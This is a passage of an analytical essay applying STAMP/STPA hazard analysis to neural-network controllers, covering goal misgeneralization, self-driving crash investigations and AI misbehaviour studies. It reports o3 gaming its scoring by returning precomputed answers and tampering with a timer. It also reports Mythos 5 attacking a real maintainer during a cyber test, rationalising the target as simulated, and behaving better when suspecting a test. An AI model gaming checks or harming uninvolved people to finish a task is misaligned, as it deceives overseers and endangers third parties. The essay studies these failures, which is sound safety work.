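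Langosco and colleagues did narrow down the goal with further experiments, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". The trained system had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. They found that the critic had learned to value a location, while the actor had learned a direction. The actor doesn't consult the critic's estimate when it plays, which is a reason not to treat the critic as the process model.

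In another experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. After they excluded runs where the line was in the way, the agent went for the gem in 89% of the remaining 102. One analyst could say that the agent wanted something yellow, and another that it mistook the gem for its target. Training had never given the agent a reason to distinguish its target from other yellow things, so there may be no fact about which explanation is right.

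In a similar variant, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It may have come to value keys for their own sake, or may still have been acting as if keys were scarce.

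Later researchers mostly dealt with the ambiguity by changing the training. Langosco and colleagues had already found that random coin positions in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them anywhere. Varying the levels is a good repair, but it doesn't reveal what was wrong before, because it could teach an agent to recognise coins in new places, to prefer coins to level ends, or both.

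*CoinRun* (2023) reports an attempt to resolve the ambiguity after training. The standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the moved coin only 3.63% more often than a baseline agent, which collected it 55.5% of the time. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding hazards. A second agent, ACE, kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE went back for the coin.

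An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin isn't always at the end of the level, but not which of the two is rewarded. ACE's preference for the coin must therefore have come partly from its design or its earlier training. The experiment shows that new observations can help correct a learned goal, which makes it harder to attribute the original error to goals alone.

### Stating the right strategy and not following it

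Language models can at least describe what they are doing. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model on a task with a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The prompt lists every earlier press and its reward, so the model has all the information it needs.

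In their illustration, green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow. A greedy player presses red again. A better player tries yellow, since it may pay more. The standard method, called upper confidence bound, presses the button with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average payment so far, $N_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, $t$ is the number of presses in total, and $c$ sets how much to value exploration. A button that nobody has tried comes first.

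The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Yet when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning they pressed the button that had done best so far. A greedy press isn't always a mistake, because that button may be the best of all, but the models settled on one far too early. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only about 45% of them.

Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. In STAMP's terms, the "knowing" is mostly knowledge of how to choose, which belongs to the control algorithm. The models stated one control algorithm and carried out another. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model follows the rule it states, even if the stated rule is sensible and the model wrote it just before acting.

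The smallest model had a cruder problem: it copied the most frequent choice in its history. When the researchers filled that history with repetitions of one button, it chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of what the button paid. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. The small model's input already included the payments, so more accurate information about them would probably not have helped.

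Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed the gap and made them explore more. Because training changed the reasoning and the action together, we can't tell from the improvement which of the two was at fault. These were also small and medium-sized models from 2024, and much stronger models may not fail at this task.

### Asking a model whether the user wanted this

METR found a similar gap in a model that understood its tasks much better. When METR tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on programming and AI research tasks, o3 sometimes exploited the scoring system instead of solving the problem. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and tampered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

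METR's researchers then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. This makes it hard to blame the cheating on a misunderstanding of the task, as one could with older game-playing agents that had no information about what their designers intended. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, and a process-model flaw is a reasonable explanation in those cases.

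The researchers also added four different instructions to one task's prompt without changing the task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to exploit the scoring. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and most runs still included such a plan. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

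These results suggest that the fault lies in the control algorithm. The model could identify what the user wanted, and spelling this out in the instructions barely changed its behaviour. But METR asked o3 the question and gave it the extra instructions on different tasks, so no single task received the full test.

Exploits were more than 43 times as common in a set of research tasks, where o3 could usually see the whole scoring function, as in a broader set of programming tasks. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and drew the model's attention to that option, though the research tasks may also have been harder. In STAMP's terms, o3 cheated more often on the tasks where its process model was more complete.

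### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. The model was supposed to attack only a practice network, but it also tried to get malicious code accepted by a real software maintainer who was not part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In these runs, internet access was deliberately on and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

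Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so the obvious explanation was a false belief. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. The model's reasoning didn't settle this, because it had concluded that the website it was using was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

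In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the false-belief explanation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step, removed misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 corrections, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, and that the attack wouldn't help to complete the task. They then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

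The experiment used nine levels of correction, from none to all 16, with 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each level. From about four corrections, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its attack rate stayed the same, and with all 16 corrections it continued in every run. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, as did attempting one, so the count may include runs in which the model would later have stopped.

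The researchers then added a section headed with an order not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. The model mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition, though it had not acted on the facts that made the prohibition appropriate. The simplest interpretation is that its control algorithm doesn't turn "this would harm an uninvolved person" into "don't do it". The added section also repeated that the targets were real, so the prohibition may not account for the whole change, but 16 corrections of that kind had had no effect without the prohibition.

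Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all.

### Beliefs that follow the action

Another AISI experiment complicates this interpretation. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs that began with all 16 corrections. As the attack went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task.

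The model had found nothing that justified this. Järviniemi and colleagues used a second model to assess what Mythos 5 had observed during these runs. The second model found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

They also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models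 did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, but they lacked the information about training to check. In the notation above, the goal $g$ would then enter the update rule, alongside the controller's last action:

$$m_t = U(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, g)$$

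A controller's goal shouldn't affect whether it believes that a person exists. If it does, correcting the belief may work only briefly, because the controller will tend to rebuild the belief its plan depends on. An analyst can still distinguish the belief from the decision at any one moment, but an engineer can't expect to repair them separately.

This explanation would be stronger if the researchers had also varied the goal. They could have kept the 16 corrections, given the model a task that attacking the maintainer couldn't advance, and checked whether its stated belief still drifted. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the drift came from the model's earlier actions, which it may have treated as evidence that someone had allowed them.

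*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a related pattern in separate incidents. Claude models were told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, so they began with a false belief that somebody else had supplied. Anthropic identified two recurring faults in these incidents: biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, or a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. The first is close to a flaw in updating the process model, and the second is close to a flaw in the control algorithm.

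### Whether the answer is the belief that drives the action

All of this relies on models' answers to questions, and a question may prompt a model to work out something it never considered while acting. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may have had no belief about harm at the time, true or false.

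A model's answers also depend on how it is asked, so they can't all reflect one stable belief. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only three models, including Mythos 5, still showed clear gaps between their answers and their actions. When told to investigate the maintainer before answering, Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated.

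The models' written reasoning offers a partial reply. A progress report by METR (2025) describes experiments in which models received clues to the right answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it had used one. So written reasoning may be good evidence about complicated decisions, such as planning a long attack. It is worse evidence about quick ones, and Schmied and colleagues' button-pressing experiments show that a model can reason correctly and then take an action that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

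Even if a correct answer doesn't reflect the belief behind the action, it shows, as an accurate probe does, that the information reached the network and that the network could draw the right conclusion from it. This rules out a missing sensor or a missing fact, but the controller may still fail to use that information when it acts, and STAMP has no agreed way to classify that failure. An analyst could call the process model incomplete at the moment of action, or the control algorithm defective for never checking the information. The repair would be much the same either way, which is to make the controller consider who might be harmed before it acts. Researchers could test this by leaving the model's answer in its context and letting it continue.

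### Whether a model believes what it is told

Correcting a model's information is also less direct than changing a sensor reading, because a language model may doubt what it is told, whereas a brake unit acts on whatever signal its touchdown switch sends. METR concedes that its story about helping scientists was contrived and that o3 could probably tell, so the 14 runs out of 20 don't show how o3 would behave if it believed the stakes were real.

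AISI's experiment handles this better, because the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation as well as describing it. As they added corrections, its answers became more accurate but its attack rate didn't change. If it had disbelieved the corrections, its answers should have stayed wrong. But the later drift means that a correct answer at the start doesn't guarantee a correct belief twenty turns later. On a long task, this test needs repeated questions, preferably asked in copies of the run so that they don't affect what happens next.

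### Suspicion of being tested

A model may also have a belief about whether the whole situation is a test, which the analyst never meant to vary. This belief can make the model behave worse or better than it would in real use. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt. If it suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave well for that reason. In both cases, the control algorithm could be the same as in real use, with only the process model different.

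AISI found both suspicions in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. These rates therefore don't show how GPT-6 Astra would treat a target it believed was real.

The newer Anthropic models looked much safer, with Mythos 5.1 attempting delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains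 the change. In STAMP's terms, the question is again whether the control algorithm or the process model changed.

Safe behaviour can also mislead when it depends on a belief about what will work. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main objection in its reasoning was that the attack would run into practical obstacles. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's restraint could therefore disappear as soon as the attack becomes easier.

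Suspicion is a smaller problem for the main finding about Mythos 5. In 9% of runs of the repeated incident, it considered whether its results were simulated. It raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of the larger set of scenarios, although it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose. Sixteen notes stating that a person is real might well make a model suspicious, but suspicion of an alignment test should have lowered its attack rate, which didn't fall.

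## Hazard analyses of neural-network controllers

Several hazard analysts have applied STPA to systems that include a neural network, but most didn't divide the network itself into a control algorithm and a process model. They instead applied the division to something they could inspect, such as the software that estimates an aircraft's position, the developers who train the network or the people who supervise it. One study labels the parts of a learning agent with STAMP's two terms, and another drops the terms and uses experiments to look for failures.

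These analyses mostly recommend sensible safeguards. They are much weaker at explaining why a network produced a poor control action when its information was good, and the most detailed one recommends repairs for flaws in both the control algorithm and the process model together.

### Beliefs from outside the network

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The network's commands for pitch, roll, speed and yaw go through a safety filter before they reach the aircraft. A separate monitor hands control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds its limits on quantities such as speed and angle of attack.

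Hobbs and colleagues explain STAMP's control algorithm and process model, and suggest that in ordinary control engineering the process model might be a state estimator. But their diagram shows the neural network as a single box. The network receives reports on both aircraft from the airframe box, which contains the sensors.

Much of the process model is therefore outside the network. If the wingman gets too close because the airframe reports the wrong position, the analysis traces the faulty report to a sensor. If the network gives an unsafe command of its own, the only cause the analysis lists is "training that does not consider safety constraints". This division is close to Thomas's first two classes of scenario, which also depend on whether the input was right.

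The network must still estimate some things that the reports don't supply, such as where the lead's jet wash is. Hobbs and colleagues want the wingman to stay at least 50 feet from the path that the lead has flown in the last 60 seconds. A network that strays into this zone may have estimated the path wrongly, or it may have estimated it correctly but given too little weight to avoiding it. The proposed remedy in both cases is to penalise such behaviour in training.

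The safety filter also makes the reason less important. It takes the network's desired command $u_{\text{des}}$ and finds the nearest command that meets every safety constraint:

$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \ \text{for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the aircraft, and the constraints $BC_i$ keep the wingman away from the lead and inside the permitted airspace. The filter should correct a dangerous command whether the network wrongly predicted the lead's next move or commanded too tight a turn. But $x$ comes from the same airframe reports that the network uses, so one wrong report can cause errors in both the filter and the network. In that case, Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window. Their design depends on separating errors in the state report from errors in how the network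 uses it, but it doesn't require dividing the network itself into a process model and a control algorithm.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a hazard analysis done before a real flight. In July 2023, a US Air Force squadron tested the XQ-58A, a drone in the military's largest class, with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning controlling it. The agents' inputs included the drone's state, its safety limits and other entities around it. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, control passed between humans, a conventional autopilot and the AI software during a flight. These handoffs create a hazard because two controllers may have conflicting information about which of them is flying the drone. An analyst can study this hazard without examining the network's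 internals.

### Labelling the parts of a learning agent

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI systems using three cases: a linear regression model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning agent that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

The hazard analysis of the insulin agent keeps STAMP's division. It labels the agent's map of its environment the process model and its reward model the control algorithm. Calling the map a process model is reasonable if the agent has one, but many agents, including the Sokoban-playing agent, learn without any component built to predict the results of their actions.

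The second label is harder to accept because a reward scores outcomes, whereas the policy chooses the dose, and training may have fitted the policy badly to the reward. Suppose the agent correctly predicts how insulin will affect the patient, and the reward penalises dangerously low blood sugar heavily enough, but the agent still gives too much insulin because its training stopped too early. Both labelled parts are sound, so the fault is in neither. Elsewhere in the paper, Rismani and colleagues count a training deficiency as an inadequate control algorithm. That would cover this case, but it would also cover a deficiency that made the agent predict insulin's effects wrongly.

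In the analysis of the sepsis model, the two terms mostly describe people and procedures. Developers who overestimate how well the model will work on new patients have an incorrect mental model. A tuning procedure that favours overall accuracy over what matters clinically is a poorly designed control algorithm. The terms work better here because developers can say what they believed and somebody wrote down the tuning procedure.

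Rismani and colleagues looked beyond the model and drew their diagrams around data collection, development and use, because the people they consulted had little insight into what a trained model had learned and little control over it. They also point out that the sepsis alarm is only advice while physicians are free to ignore it, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. Hospital policy can therefore determine whether the alarm has its own process model under STAMP, even if the software stays the same.

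### Tracing faults back to training

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. All of them treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis, and only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues object that a network may fail because of its data, architecture or training, and that analysts can't fully understand these causes by observing failures in operation.

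Their own method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the network. They demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network. This kind of network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Apart from occasional exploratory actions, the system then picks the action with the highest estimate:

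$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The analysis includes an ordinary unsafe control action, in which the system doesn't give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA lists possible causes in development, such as an incomplete reward function or the wrong training settings, and in the network itself. The convolutional layers, which scan the input through small windows, may lose detail because their windows or steps are too large, or the estimated Q values may differ from the true ones.

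Losing detail is close to a process-model flaw, because the network can't respond to a pedestrian who has disappeared from its early layers. A wrong $Q$ value is harder to classify, because the value combines how likely a collision is with how bad it would be. If an analyst took STAMP's terms literally, the one-line rule that picks the action with the highest $Q$ value would be the control algorithm, and $Q$ would be the process model. Almost every flaw would then count as a false belief, as happened when Leveson and Thomas treated the gains of a PID controller as beliefs.

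Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what the developers did in training. They suggest that a wrong Q value may come from poor generalisation, rare rewards or too little exploration, and recommend changes to training for each. This is practical because developers keep records of training and can change it. The network's layers are a less promising place to look for the boundary between belief and decision. In the Othello network, no single layer held the representation of the board.

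DeepSTPA also calls oversized windows and wrong Q values unsafe control actions. In ordinary STPA, the unsafe control action would be the missing brake signal, and these errors would be possible causes of it.

### Mission phases instead of parts

In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues drop the separation between control algorithm and process model. They replace the usual control structure with the phases of the drone's mission: takeoff and travel, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The network trains on the whole mission, but the analysts test each phase separately.

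The analysts report results for obstacle avoidance. Each run starts with a tree between the drone and its target. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 m/s. The analysts list four unsafe control actions: failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, acting too late, and acting too weakly.

However, "obstacle avoidance" is the analysts' name for the combined effect of many smaller commands, not a command that the drone issues. Because they judge it from the drone's path, the unsafe action is hard to distinguish from its result. If a drone starts to turn in good time and still hits the tree, its avoidance was too weak almost by definition.

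Senczyszyn and colleagues then look for loss scenarios by changing the conditions and watching what happens.

| Obstacle | Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

With 20 runs in each condition, the difference between still air and 9 m/s is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 9 and 18 m/s, 11 successes against 8, could easily be.

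They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in its training. This seems too generous. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost a quarter. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which they list as a hazard.

### A missing belief about wind or a poor response to it

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures at 9 m/s mainly to avoidance actions that were sometimes too small and sometimes too large, but this does not explain why the size was wrong. The drone may have had no estimate of the wind and made a correction that would have been right in still air, which would be a process-model flaw. Or it may have registered the wind but failed to allow for it, which would be a control-algorithm flaw.

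A simple calculation shows why the drone's path can't settle this. Suppose the drone has to end up a distance $D$ to one side to clear the tree, and the wind will push it by $w$ in that direction, with $w$ negative if the wind blows towards the tree. The drone registers a fraction $c$ of the wind and allows for a fraction $k$ of what it registers. It therefore moves itself by $D - kcw$, and its final distance to the side is

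$$D - kcw + w = D + (1 - kc)\,w$$

If $kc$ is less than 1, the drone falls short when the wind blows towards the tree and goes too far when the wind blows away from it. Both errors appeared in the experiment. They would appear whether the drone had no information about the wind ($c = 0$) or had the information but did not use it ($k = 0$), because only the product $kc$ affects the path. Similarly, only the sum and product of the two gains affected the lane-keeping car.

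Another possible explanation is that the drone overreacts, swinging too far one way and then the other. Recording the wind direction in each run would help check this, because overreaction should cause errors in both directions even when the wind is steady.

The drone may also have lacked the information it needed. Its sensors are a laser rangefinder, GPS and an inertial unit, none of which measures wind directly. The network might infer the wind from the drone's drift or tilt, but that depends on what each reading contains and whether the network has a memory. If the inputs contained too little information, the drone mainly needs a better sensor or a memory.

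In the strongest wind, even a perfect controller might have hit the tree in some runs, because the wind speed of 18 m/s was higher than the drone's maximum allowed speed.

To find out, the researchers could first run a planning program on the same simulated drone and give it the exact wind. If the planner also fails, the drone's limits caused the failure. The researchers could then train one probe to read the wind from the network's inputs and another to read it from the activations. If neither probe can recover the wind, the information was probably missing from the inputs. If only the input probe can, the network probably discarded it.

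If the network's activations encode an estimate of the wind, the researchers could edit them to indicate wind while the air is still. A drone that uses the estimate should then lean as if the wind were real. If it doesn't react, and the same editing method works for other facts, such as the position of the tree, then the network probably encodes the wind without using it.

This would distinguish the extreme cases but not intermediate ones, such as a drone that registers half the wind and fully allows for that half. A probe trained on the true wind would learn to double the network's estimate. Comparing mission phases could help, because the drone must also allow for wind when landing. If the drone underestimates the wind, its allowance should be too small by about the same fraction in both phases. If it fails only near trees, its response to obstacles is the more likely fault. Senczyszyn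 and colleagues already test the phases separately, so they could make this comparison without examining the network's internals.

The method also includes tests with noisy, blocked or delayed sensors and with slow actuators. Blocking a sensor would help separate the two kinds of flaw, because it changes the information the drone receives without changing its flight dynamics. The reported results cover only wind and obstacles.

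They changed the training in two ways without deciding between the explanations. They added stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They don't report how the retrained drone performed. Better performance alone wouldn't show which flaw the drone had before, because they made both changes together.

### Moving the split to human supervisors

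*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP's two classes to sort the ways people might lose control of AI. It defines an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the controlled process, based on what it learned in training. This definition covers lasting knowledge, but it doesn't obviously cover the controller's estimate of the present state.

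They then leave AI controllers aside and analyse an arrangement in which the controller is a human, such as an employee of the company that provides the AI, and the AI is part of the controlled process.

Barrett and colleagues classify an AI's unintended goals as errors in the human supervisor's process model. The supervisor believes that training optimised the AI for $X$, but the reward specified a slightly different goal $X'$, or the AI came to pursue some other goal $Y$, and the tests didn't reveal the difference. They put AI systems that hide their abilities or behave well only during tests in the same category.

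The supervisor's control algorithm can have its own flaws. Safety rules may be missing, or people may relax them after a lucky period without accidents. Supervisors may react too slowly, or may know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much to do so.

The main advantage of this approach is that it separates problems that need different solutions. A company that doesn't know its AI is unsafe needs better tests, while one that knows and carries on needs different incentives, or someone with the power to stop it. An investigator could often use interviews and internal documents to tell which kind of company it is, without a method for reading goals from a network.

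The disadvantage is that the analysis leaves out why the AI acted as it did. Barrett and colleagues give an example in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. If the agent misses a threat, it may have failed to recognise a euphemism, or it may have recognised it but required too much evidence before raising a flag. In both cases, the supervisors wrongly believed that the AI was reliable enough. They could fix the problem in different ways, such as adding new terms to look for or making the AI more sensitive to existing ones, but to choose between them, they need to know why the AI missed the threat.

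The AI's beliefs matter even more when it refuses an instruction because it thinks obeying would create a hazard. Barrett and colleagues attribute the refusal to a failure of the supervisor's process model, assuming that the AI understands the system better than the supervisor. Somebody would have to check whether the AI was right, which requires analyzing the AI's own process model.

They also list unintended goals a second time, under the controlled process. This is defensible, since they say that most scenarios involve several components. If the supervisors know about the goals and deploy the AI anyway, the supervisors have no false belief about it, so only the entry under the controlled process applies.

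The distinction between control algorithm and process model is unclear even for the human supervisors. In the bomb-threat example, Barrett and colleagues attribute five scenarios to inadequate control algorithms. But one involves a supervisor who miscalculates the AI's error rate, which is a mistake in updating beliefs, and another involves a supervisor whose process model is out of date. Applying the distinction to people makes the evidence easier to obtain, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in STAMP's definitions.

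### Demonstrations without comparison groups

Most of these studies show that a method can produce plausible scenarios, but not that it finds more real problems than another method would, or that separating the process model from the control algorithm helps.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as only partial, though they also rate DeepSTPA as more costly and difficult. They assigned these ratings themselves. The STPA results came from another team's analysis of a basic emergency brake, whereas Qi and colleagues applied DeepSTPA to a particular learned controller, so the difference could be due to the analysts or the system rather than the method.

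Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that RL-STPA could reveal problems that standard evaluations miss. But an engineer who tested the drone in stronger winds would have found the same drop in success. Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone would not reveal the danger of a physician trusting it too much. Their argument is plausible but would be more convincing if a second team had tried such an audit and missed the problem. Barrett and colleagues say they didn't compare their framework with any other.

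Such comparisons are feasible. MIT's Partnership for Systems Approaches to Safety (PSAS) lists a blind study comparing STPA with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from a system's intended operation. Researchers could run a similar comparison for a neural network by giving several teams the same controller and asking only some of them to use STAMP's two classes.

To test the split between control algorithm and process model, researchers would also need controllers with known flaws. They could train one drone with no information about the wind, and another with good information but a reward that makes it reluctant to turn. Teams of analysts would then look for the flaw without knowing which drone they had. The split would be useful in practice if teams that separated algorithm flaws from process-model flaws identified the flaw more often and chose repairs that worked better than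 other teams did. Counting the scenarios each team listed wouldn't be enough, because analysts with more headings to fill tend to write longer lists.

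## What crash investigations and recalls could establish

After several incidents with self-driving cars, investigators could at least partly distinguish errors in the software's process model from errors in its decisions, because the software had recorded intermediate results, such as how it had classified an object, and engineers knew how its decisions depended on those results. For Tesla's driver assistance, which the company describes as end-to-end, the public record isn't enough to tell which kind of error occurred.

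Engineers have often built self-driving software in modules. A perception module identifies and tracks objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path. Any of these may be a neural network, but engineers decide what passes between them, such as the label "bicycle" and a predicted path. If the planner receives nothing else about the bicycle, a log of these signals records the process model at the time of the decision.

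Two US agencies investigate such cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the crash and that the software first classified her as a vehicle. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the label then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch the software did not use her earlier positions to predict her path.

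The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Finding | Class in STAMP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
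| The label kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Process model (updating) | Logged labels and their times |
| Each new label wiped out her path history | Process model (updating) | Logged labels and predicted paths, plus knowledge of the tracking software |
| The design made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks | Process model (how people move) | Knowledge of the prediction software |
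| The software waited one second before braking | Control algorithm | Logged times of the warning and the braking, plus knowledge of the design |

The crosswalk finding fits better under the process model, because the omission affected where the software predicted Herzberg would go, and the planner then acted on that prediction. It could also count as a missing rule, like the chemical reactor's missing rule about water.

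The delay is a flaw in the control algorithm because it applied after the software had registered the danger. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the operator was looking down towards her phone, so the delay relied on a second controller who wasn't watching the road. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, so removing the delay might not have been enough.

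The flaws also made each other worse. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path when it first detected her, a one-second delay would still have left 4.6 seconds to brake. Because the prediction failed, the delay used up most of the remaining time.

This analysis required both the logs and an explanation from someone who knew the code, and the investigators had both. The logs can show a one-second gap between warning and braking, but they can't show whether a deliberate rule or a slow processor caused it.

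Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the crash was avoidable with the same sensors. It doesn't show how much each flaw contributed, because Uber had changed the system extensively and the comparison tests all the changes together.

### Cruise's decision to pull over

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

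According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software chose whether to pull over out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was (for example, frontal or side) and how severe it seemed. Cruise reported that in the crash that led to the recall, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Given that wrong classification, the rule did what its designers intended.

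Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The information had therefore reached the car, so this is one of Thomas's Class 1 scenarios with respect to that camera. The fault was in how the software updated its process model.

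The rule was also partly at fault, because it allowed a car that had just hit something to move off before establishing where a person might be. Such a rule is safe only if the software rarely misjudges a collision, but sensors are most likely to have an obstructed view during a collision.

The repair doesn't show which flaw Cruise fixed. Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and that the updated software would keep them stationary in similar cases. Either better recognition of side and frontal impacts or a more cautious rule could produce that behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* names only the "Collision Detection Subsystem", and Cruise made no entry for the cause of the defect. That subsystem both detected collisions and triggered the attempt to pull over, so it crossed STAMP's boundary between belief and decision.

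### Waymo and the school buses

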